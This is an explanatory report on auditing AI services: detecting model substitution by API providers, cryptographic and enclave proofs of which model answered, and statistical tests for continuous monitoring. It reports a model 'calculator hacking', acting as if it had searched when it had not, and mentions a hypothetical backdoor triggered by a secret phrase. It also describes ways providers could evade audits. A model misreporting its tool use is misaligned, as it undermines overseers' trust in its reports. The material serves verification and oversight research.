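Both cheap methods found apparent changes in live services. Log probability tracking flagged 37 apparent changes across 189 endpoints over more than four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. When researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply, so the number of real changes is unknown.

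The method based on tied inputs found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral 7B model to an entirely different 14B model. Frequent checks raise the chance of false alarms, so auditors need other statistical methods to control them.

### How often services differ from the model they name

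The strongest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that sold access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they sent requests. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints appeared to serve a different model from the one named. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

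In tests where the researchers knew whether the model had been substituted, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 4.67% and 18.67% for the MMD test. If these rates apply to the live services, false alarms would explain about one of the eleven failures. But some mismatches involved a newer version of the named model, not a cheaper one, and a fingerprint match does not prove which model is running. Three services are also too small a sample to represent the market.

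Differences between a model's official API and resellers' services can distort safety research. In one jailbreak test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's own API but only about 0.67 through the resellers tested. A researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated how harmful the responses from Google's own API were.

Established providers' versions of the same model also differ. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for the open model gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, and attributed them to quantisation and low-level software. Quantisation compresses the model, which may break a promise to customers, but ordinary software differences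 don't necessarily do so.

### Honest variation and partial substitution

Providers choose different temperatures, hardware and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that even the software that runs a model can change its test results. A very sensitive test will therefore flag honest providers, while a less sensitive one may miss real substitution.

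The problem is worse when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. If a fraction ε of answers comes from a substitute R, the user receives the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when a quantised copy supplied 20% of the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin did better by prompting for random numbers and strings, because each model's responses to such prompts have characteristic biases. When another model answered 30% of requests, their method detected this 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, though only for pairs of models whose replies differed enough.

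Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead look for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. They run a local copy of the model and use it to calculate the surprisal of each answer, which is high when the copy gives the answer's words low probabilities. They then calculate

z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

A provider's choice of temperature shifts most answers in the same direction, so the researchers first adjust the temperature of the local copy until the scores centre on zero. Then they count the answers with z above 3. To set a limit for that count, they run the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choose a number that each would rarely exceed.

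With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in API charges, this method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in no more than 6.9% of simulated audits. The researchers also adjusted two older tests, the MMD test and one from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), to tolerate the same legitimate configurations. The second, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ranks each answer among about 100 from a local copy. Neither adjusted test detected 10% substitution in the main short-answer experiments.

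The newer method also has weaknesses. In one setting, it almost never detected that the previous release of a Qwen model had replaced the current one. It also flagged, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, a provider that openly added its own system prompt. That is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know which weights are running, but useful to an auditor whose conclusion depends on the system prompt.

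### How substitution can escape a test

All these tests depend on the auditor being treated like other users. A provider could switch models only at busy times, or only for customers on cheap plans, and an auditor with an expensive account might never see the substitute. Spreading requests across accounts and times of day would help, but an audit could still miss rare substitutions by chance. If a provider replaces 1% of answers at random, an audit of 200 requests has a 13% chance of receiving no substituted answers (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

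A dishonest provider could also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends familiar benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A stream of requests containing only "x" would be even easier to spot. Ordinary user prompts are harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

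Providers can block some tests without faking answers. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token requests used in log probability tracking. Chauvin and colleagues do not give a reason for the change.

Every test of identity also needs a trusted reference, and outsiders cannot run their own copy of a closed model such as Claude. *AgentProv* (2026) suggests using the developer's API as the reference when checking resellers. Its test offers a model several equivalent tools and records which it picks, on the theory that an added system prompt will affect this choice less than it affects the wording of an answer. Because the developer's API is the reference, the test cannot show whether that API serves the model that auditors examined.

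An auditor working inside the company could save answers from the version it examined, then compare them with answers from ordinary customer accounts. If the answers differed, the auditor would still have to find out why, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether the provider meant to change it. Matching answers would show only that the two systems behaved alike on the sampled prompts. Proving that particular weights produced a particular answer requires the provider's cooperation, through cryptography or secure hardware.

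## Cryptographic and hardware proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret model produced a particular answer, and a customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. An alternative that takes less computation is attestation, in which a secure chip signs a statement about the code it is running and the data it is using.

### How to prove something about a secret model

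Suppose a developer wants to prove that a model with secret weights W answered the prompt x with the text y. The procedure has four steps:

1. Commitment: the developer publishes C, a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. Computation: the developer runs the model on x, obtains y and records the intermediate results.
3. Proof: from this record, the developer calculates a file, π, which it would have almost no chance of producing if y were wrong.
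4. Verification: the customer gives C, x, y and π to a checking program, which accepts or rejects the proof.

The fingerprint, C, usually comes from a hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one weight produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The developer therefore cannot publish C for one model and later claim it belongs to another. Developers can also hash the weights, W, together with a secret random number, r, so that C = H(W, r). This stops outsiders from confirming a guess about the weights.

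The proof shows only that the developer knows a W and an r such that H(W, r) = C, and that the model with weights W turns x into y. *JSTprove* (2025) lists the three properties a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means an honest developer can always convince the customer. Soundness means a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero-knowledge means the customer learns nothing about the secret inputs except that the statement is true.

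A checker can verify a long calculation without repeating it. A simple example is multiplying two matrices (large grids of numbers), which makes up most of the work in a language model. Suppose somebody claims that A × B = D, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime p. The checker picks a column of random numbers, v, where each entry can take p values, and compares A(Bv) with Dv. The two always match if D is correct, but if D contains even one error, they match with a probability of at most 1/p. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

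This check would still require the customer to see the weights. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random tests to data the developer has committed to but not revealed. The developer first rewrites the model's calculation as an arithmetic circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications. The random choices must be unpredictable, because somebody who knew v in advance could invent a wrong D that passes. In many systems, a hash of the developer's commitments determines these choices, so the developer cannot pick convenient ones and the customer does not have to take part. Short proofs of this type are called zkSNARKs.

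### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows which model produced an answer, but the answer may still be false and the model may still be dangerous. If someone trained a model to give bomb-making instructions when a prompt contains a secret phrase, those instructions would still have valid proofs.

The proof also does not show that C belongs to the model the auditors tested, but they can establish this by requesting proofs of the model's answers during the audit. If later proofs for customers' answers match that C, the weights have not changed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version is running received considerable attention at the event, because it would let users tell whether outside evaluations still apply. Such proofs could also help a developer detect tampering by its own staff.

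A proof about weights does not cover the filters or routing around the model. The system prompt is part of the input x, so a provider that adds secret instructions would have to reveal them to the customer or use a more complicated proof that hides them.

### FlashProve

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for large models. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, proposed combining many small proofs into one. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable published early results from a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, with prompts and answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

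Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system called FlashProve on November 2. Anthropic's researchers built it with colleagues from institutions including EPFL and MIT, and with help from Claude. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. In many of its layers, Maverick sends each token to one of 128 sub-networks, called experts, and to one more that every token shares, so only about 17 billion weights are active for any token. FlashProve takes advantage of this design. Its prover, the program that makes the proofs, does most of its computation on the active weights. It also proves that the model sent each token to the right expert, without revealing which one.

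According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then serves for about 16 million requests. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, plus a proof for each request. The most detailed account of the tests outside Anthropic's own documents is 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese summary of the technical report. It compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier open-source system that produced a proof for the same model:

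| | FlashProve | VerInf |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for making proofs | One H100 | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 58 seconds, or about 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 | 14.3 hours |
| Size of the proof | 19 MB | 93.6 GB |
| Time to check the proof | 17 seconds | 17.7 hours |

The H100 is much more powerful, and the two systems proved somewhat different things, so only part of the improvement in the table comes from the method. But proof size does not depend on chip speed, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

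Anthropic's main speed figure, 110 tokens per second, counts mostly prompt tokens. It comes from a batch of 24 requests, each filling a 1,024-token window, that took 223 seconds. Each proof in this test checked only the first output token after the prompt. The team also tried checking every token of a reply and measured no difference in the time required. Counting only reply tokens, the speed in that second test was about 39 tokens per second.

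Proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary service takes to process the prompt, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary service was at its busiest. Ordinary services need extra time to write a reply one token at a time, so the ratio for a complete answer would probably be lower.

FlashProve's limits rule out most commercial use for now. The prompt and answer together cannot exceed 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) adds that the model must always choose its most likely token, whereas most chatbots choose with some randomness. FlashProve also uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while ordinary services use approximate decimals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the two versions could choose differently, and an honest provider might be unable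 to prove its own answer.

FlashProve makes its proofs after the customer has received the reply, because few people would wait a minute for each message. If an attacker has tampered with a reply, the customer may act on it before the check fails. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

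Anthropic also suggests using such proofs in agreements to slow AI development. A company that had promised to use its chips only to run existing models could give a regulator proofs of the answers those models produced. According to 孙's summary, however, the proofs would show only that this work took place. The company could be training a new model on other chips at the same time. Another proposed use is to prove that a search found nothing. For example, before releasing code, a developer could prove that a model had spent a million tokens looking for a security flaw in it and found none. The proof would show that the search took place, but poor instructions could have made the search useless.

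### Proving a test result

A developer could also prove a score on a whole test without revealing the model. The developer would commit to the weights, prove that those weights produced each answer, and prove that the answers were graded and counted correctly. South and colleagues explored this approach in 2024 using zkSNARKs. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues judged it orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware.

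FlashProve's speed makes the idea look more practical. To support with 95% confidence the earlier claim that a chatbot gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, a developer would need a random sample of at least 2,995 requests, even if none of the answers were harmful. At FlashProve's batch speed, one H100 could prove all the answers in under eight hours, provided each request and reply fitted within the 1,024-token window. The developer would also need to commit to the grader's weights and prove its judgements, because the grader is usually another AI model.

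The developer must publish the commitment C before the auditor writes the questions, so that the developer cannot have trained the model on them. Otherwise, it could train on the questions and then produce a valid proof of an excellent score. Pre-registration is also necessary, because a company could test five versions and publish only the proof for the best one.

### Checking a random sample

Proving every answer would multiply a provider's costs, but an auditor can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a provider sends a fraction ε of requests to another model, and every such request would fail the check, the probability that n random checks catch at least one is

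1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a provider sends 1% of requests to another model, 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). The number of checks needed is the same whether the provider handles a million requests or a billion, but it depends on the rate of substitution. The same 95% chance takes 2,995 checks at a rate of 0.1% and 29 at a rate of 10%.

For a provider with a million requests a day, 299 proofs would cover about 0.03% of a day's requests. Even if each proof took 95 times the GPU time of an ordinary request, the proofs would add less than 3% to the provider's total GPU time that day. The auditor could check them in about an hour and a half on one computer.

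The calculation holds only if the provider commits to its answers before learning which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could use the genuine model for those 299 requests and the cheap one for everything else. It could also rerun those requests on the genuine model after seeing the auditor's list and hand over the new answers as the originals.

To prevent this, the provider can calculate a hash of every request and answer, then combine and hash these in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The provider publishes the final hash at the end of the day, and the auditor draws the sample only afterwards. The provider then reveals each chosen answer and the neighbouring hashes on its path to the top, about 20 of them in a tree of a million entries. If the provider has changed an answer since publishing, the final hash calculated from these will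 not match the published one. A provider could still leave substituted requests out of the tree, so customers need a way to confirm that it contains their requests.

The checks must also be able to detect a substituted model. If a proof covers only one token, a cheaper model will often choose the same token as the genuine one, and the check will pass. If the two models agree half the time, each check of a substituted request has only a 50% chance of failing, and the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299. Proofs that cover the complete reply largely remove this problem, because two models seldom write the same long answer word for word.

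*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks to the calculation behind a single answer. The provider commits to the intermediate results in a Merkle tree, then reveals the results along a few randomly chosen paths through the model. On Llama 2 7B and a small image model, this cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but checking only a sample can miss an error that a full proof would catch.

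### Secure hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory. Even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside it. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the software and signs them with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. Anyone who knows the hashes of the approved software can compare them with those in the attestation.

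Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, from June 2025, describes a design that uses attestation to protect model weights and customers' messages. A separate server holds the decryption keys and releases them only to a machine whose attestation matches the reviewed code. The same mechanism can support an audit.

Schnabl and colleagues designed such an audit for a developer that will not reveal its weights and an auditor that will not reveal its questions. First, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test. The enclave then starts and produces an attestation and an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, encrypt their material with the key and send it in. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a new attestation that links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the grading code. A public log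 stores the result.

The system also checks that customers are using the audited model. When a customer connects, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Otherwise, the customer receives each answer with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score. A customer who received a dangerous answer could give this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

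Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. On general knowledge, the model scored 51.4% in the enclave, and 48.6% and 52.6% in two runs on ordinary processors. They attribute the difference to randomness in the answers. An uncompressed copy on a GPU scored 58.9%.

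The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on the GPU, because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost without an enclave. Some newer GPUs, including the H100, have their own secure mode, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version that used one to cost as little as five times the ordinary price. In 2025, this mode could not combine several GPUs, so it could not run the largest models.

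Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also taken part in enclave trials. An enclave lets them run a test without Anthropic sharing its weights or the institute sharing its questions. But it gives the auditor less freedom than white-box access. An auditor who receives only a total score cannot search the answers for unexpected failures.

### Whom one has to trust

A customer who checks a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the cryptography, the source of the commitment and the checking program, but not the provider, its staff or its chips. The checking program is a weakness. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a valid-looking proof of a result it had not achieved.

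Anthropic tried to reduce this risk with Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It used Lean to prove the protocol's main properties and to write a slow checking program that accepts only statements the soundness proof covers. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that customers would normally use a faster program written in C++. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The prover has not been mathematically verified either. A bug in it should not get a false statement past a correct checking program, but it could leak information about the weights.

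Users of an enclave have to trust the company that designed the secure hardware and whoever has physical control of the machine. Amazon filled both roles in the Amazon prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. If the same audit ran on hardware from several makers, a false result would go unnoticed only if all of them produced it. But this would also give an attacker more chances to steal the weights, since breaking into one enclave would be enough.

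The software inside the enclave matters just as much, because an attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is secure. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews failures at companies that sell access to AI models running in enclaves. One company's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another, the hardware worked as designed, but attackers got in through flaws in the software that served the model. Months earlier, volunteers who read that company's public code had reported that part of it had no password, but they missed the two flaws that let the attackers reach that part and run their own code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services depend on.

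## Measuring behaviour continuously with known error rates

Proofs and attestations can show which system is running, but an auditor still has to measure how it behaves. To check the earlier claim that an imaginary chatbot gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, the auditor has to estimate the rate from a sample. An unlucky sample can make a bad chatbot look safe or a good one look dangerous. The auditor can keep the chance of either mistake below a chosen limit, but this takes thousands of tests when the rate is so low.

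### How many tests a low rate requires

Suppose an auditor draws n requests at random and the chatbot answers all of them safely. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough trials that a chatbot exactly at the limit would get a clean result no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

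n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it gives 3,000 trials, close to the previous section's exact figure of 2,995. The rule also converts a number of trials into a limit, so after 1,000 clean trials the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000.

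If the auditor requires zero failures, honest developers can easily fail with products that meet the limit. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5 in 1,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The auditor can allow some failures but then needs a larger sample, about 4,700 trials to allow one. To give this chatbot an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 19,400 trials and would allow up to 12 failures. Products well below the limit need far fewer trials to certify than products near it.

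### Related prompts count for less

People who write tests often save effort by writing a template and varying the details. With 300 templates and 10 variants of each, an auditor has 3,000 prompts. But a chatbot that fails on one variant is more likely to fail on the others, so the prompts are not 3,000 independent trials. The usual adjustment is

effective sample = total prompts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

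where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same template. If ρ is 0.5, the test is worth 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 545 independent trials. By the rule of three, a clean result would then support a rate below about 5.5 in 1,000, which is far from the claim. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so for a test with no failures it is only a rough guide.

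The same problem arises when a tester sends one prompt many times. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapted a standard remedy, clustered standard errors, to tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such methods, cites Miller's finding that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a test whose error is three times the reported figure is only as precise as a test with about a ninth as many independent samples.

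Rewordings are not always redundant, however. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the models they were testing. One request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer it harmfully was about 5 in a trillion. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, which was for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimated chance was 1.5 in 1,000.

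An auditor therefore has to measure the correlation, but can't do so if the test produces no failures. A cautious auditor would count only the 300 templates, or use 3,000 unrelated prompts.

### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

Since the product can change at any time, the auditor will want to test it again. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a product that just meets the claim. If the auditor repeats it every week for a year with new prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

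1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

A developer that kept its promise all year would almost certainly face at least one false accusation. Adding new results to a single growing sample does not solve the problem, because anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as data arrive will eventually reject even a true claim (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

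The auditor could use a stricter limit of about 0.1% each week to keep the risk of a false alarm over the year at 5%. But they would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and because each week is judged separately, several mildly suspicious weeks in a row would never trigger an alarm.

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) compared repeated tests with their own method, which carries evidence forward. They used data on credit, health insurance and the US census to test whether models treated two groups equally. Uncorrected repeated tests raised far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted false-alarm rate with each new test mostly fixed this but made the tests slow to detect real unfairness. Their method kept false alarms within the limit and almost always detected unfairness fastest at any given false-alarm rate.

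### A bet against the claim

The method treats an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the developer's claim on every trial. The payouts are set so that the auditor cannot expect to profit if the claim is true, which means that a large profit is evidence against it. For the chatbot, a suitable bet compares the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000 with a rival rate of 3 in 1,000:

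1. After each harmful answer, multiply the stake by 0.003 / 0.001 = 3.
2. After each safe answer, multiply it by 0.997 / 0.999, or about 0.998.
3. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997 / 0.999) = 0.003 + 0.997 = 1

The game is then fair, and at any lower rate the auditor loses on average. In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Otherwise, a player who always stopped at 20 would finish with more, on average, than the 1 they started with. Ville's inequality generalises this result: the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This holds however often the auditor looks at the results, and whether the auditor stops early or continues. Statisticians call a test with this guarantee anytime-valid.

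The alarm sounds if the chatbot gives three harmful answers in about the first 150 trials, four in the first 700, or five in the first 1,250. Beyond five, the number of trials in the rule rises by about 550 for each additional harmful answer.

To find how long detection takes, the auditor calculates the average growth in the logarithm of the stake. At a true rate of 3 in 1,000 it is

0.003 × ln 3 + 0.997 × ln(0.997 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0013 per trial

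The logarithm of the stake has to grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 2,300 trials on average. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) derives this approximation in general form. The estimate is slightly too low here because the last failure usually carries the stake well past 20. Allowing for this raises the average to about 2,600.

According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a bet of this kind is equivalent to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, but without his rule for accepting the claim.

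An auditor who also wants to confirm the claim can run a second bet, this time against the assumption that the rate is at least 1 in 1,000, with an alternative of, say, 0.3 in 1,000. Each safe answer multiplies the stake by 0.9997 / 0.999, and each harmful answer by 0.3. If the true rate is 0.3 in 1,000, the stake takes about 8,800 trials on average to reach 20. With both bets running, the auditor can certify the product, report a violation or keep testing at any moment. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes regulatory audits in the same terms, with a tolerance for small violations.

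Some auditors want an estimate of the rate as well as a verdict. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid after every new result. An evaluator can therefore check the interval as results arrive and stop testing once it is narrow enough.

### When the alarm is slow or silent

The bet above can miss small violations because the stake tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 1.8 in 1,000. At 1.5 in 1,000 the claim is false, but the stake tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. The auditor can divide the stake among several rival rates, or adjust each bet in light of earlier results, as Chugg and colleagues do. Every method still needs many trials when the true rate is close to the limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* found that, near the limit, more detailed outputs did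 not always make an audit faster or more conclusive.

A long run of safe answers also makes the test slower to detect a later rise in the rate of unsafe ones. After 10,000 consecutive safe answers, the stake has fallen to about two billionths. If an update then raised the rate of unsafe answers to 3 in 1,000, the alarm would take nearly 18,000 trials on average to sound, because the auditor would first have to win back the losses.

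One remedy is to divide the original stake into 52 equal parts and start a new bet with one part each week. The total still cannot be expected to grow while the claim is true, so the alarm threshold can stay at 20 times the original stake. A part started just after an update would have to grow 1,040-fold to raise the alarm by itself. That takes about 5,400 trials, regardless of how long the clean record was before the update. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) and Zhou and colleagues both develop tests for changes that begin partway through monitoring.

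An auditor who watches several behaviours at once has more chances of a false alarm. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways to combine the bets. The simplest is to raise the alarm level in proportion to the number of behaviours. With ten behaviours, one stake would have to reach 200, which takes about 77% longer than reaching 20. Multiplying the stakes together is much faster if most of the behaviours get worse at once, but if only one does, the shrinking stakes from the other nine offset its growth. Bharti and colleagues therefore propose a test that balances the two approaches.

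### Betting tests on language models

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a betting test for a regulator who has certified a model and can reach the current version only through an API. The regulator sends each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates both answers for a property such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the difference between the scores. The regulator can also set a tolerance so that trivial changes do not trigger an alarm.

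The researchers tried this on three open models whose safety training they had partly undone. For Llama 3, the test detected even the mildest alterations almost 80% of the time using up to 2,000 answers, and larger changes needed fewer answers. False alarms stayed below 5%. However, the test compares the product with an earlier version rather than a fixed limit, so an unchanged product would pass even if the certified model was already giving too many harmful answers.

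Zhou and colleagues address audits in which people choose each new test after seeing the last result, as they do when hunting for weaknesses. Such a sample provides little information about average behaviour, so the researchers instead test whether the model meets a minimum standard for every group of inputs above a certain size. In some audits, they reached a conclusion after only 20 observations, which is possible only when failures are common in the group the auditor finds.

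A failed audit of this kind is strong evidence of a weakness. A pass shows that this auditor's search found no failing group, which supports a conclusion about the whole system only if the search method would eventually have found any failing group that existed.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the auditor always knows which answers are harmful. In practice, an AI grader usually decides. Suppose it has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of harmful answers, and 99% specificity, meaning that it passes 99% of harmless ones. If the chatbot's true rate is 1 in 1,000, the expected results for 100,000 answers are:

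| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1% of answers, 11 times the true rate, and only about 9% of its flags are correct. If the auditor used these flags uncorrected in the betting test, even a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would set off the alarm within a few hundred trials.

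If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, a formula can remove their effect on average. The share of answers flagged, f, combines correct and false flags:

f = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate, θ, gives

θ = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate for the chatbot is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.94 = 0.001, the correct answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The auditor estimates the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

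The correction works poorly when failures are rare. The same flags would give a failure rate just below zero if the grader's specificity were 98.9%, and about 2 in 1,000 if it were 99.1%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless answers.

Published studies have had this problem even with behaviour that occurs at much higher rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated specificity from 94 human labels, of which the grader got 91 right. The correction was usable only when the grader flagged at least 3.2% of cases, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero below that threshold. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one set of films depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

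For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it is more practical to have people read every answer the grader flags, which is about 33 in a test of 3,000. This removes the false flags, so the only remaining errors are harmful answers the grader missed. If the grader's sensitivity is 95%, the auditor can compensate by increasing the sample from 2,995 to about 3,150. To measure sensitivity, the auditor can deliberately collect harmful answers, for instance from a model without safety training.

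A grader's error rates can also change when the product does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. If an updated chatbot gave harmful help in a more roundabout way, the grader might miss more of it, and the measured rate of harmful help would fall while the true rate stayed the same. The auditor should therefore recheck the grader after each major update.

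### Test prompts and real conversations

An auditor can send the chatbot prepared prompts or study a sample of its conversations with users. Prepared prompts are easy to reuse and can cover rare dangers, but they may not resemble real use. Real conversations avoid this problem and give the model fewer signs of a test.

Random samples of conversations contain few dangerous requests. If one message in 2,000 asks for dangerous help, the auditor would need to draw about 6 million messages to find 3,000 such requests. The auditor can instead oversample conversations that look suspicious and give them less weight in the analysis. If a suspicious conversation is 100 times as likely to be picked as an ordinary one, it gets a hundredth of the weight. Chugg and colleagues show that betting tests remain valid with such weights, though they take longer to reach a conclusion.

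OpenAI has published the most detailed example of sampling from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and replaced the last answer in each with one written by a different model. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The resulting rates are forecasts that OpenAI can compare with rates in real use after release.

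For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the researchers looked at types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates barely moved.

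The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. The researchers estimate that, with a perfect copy of the live setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

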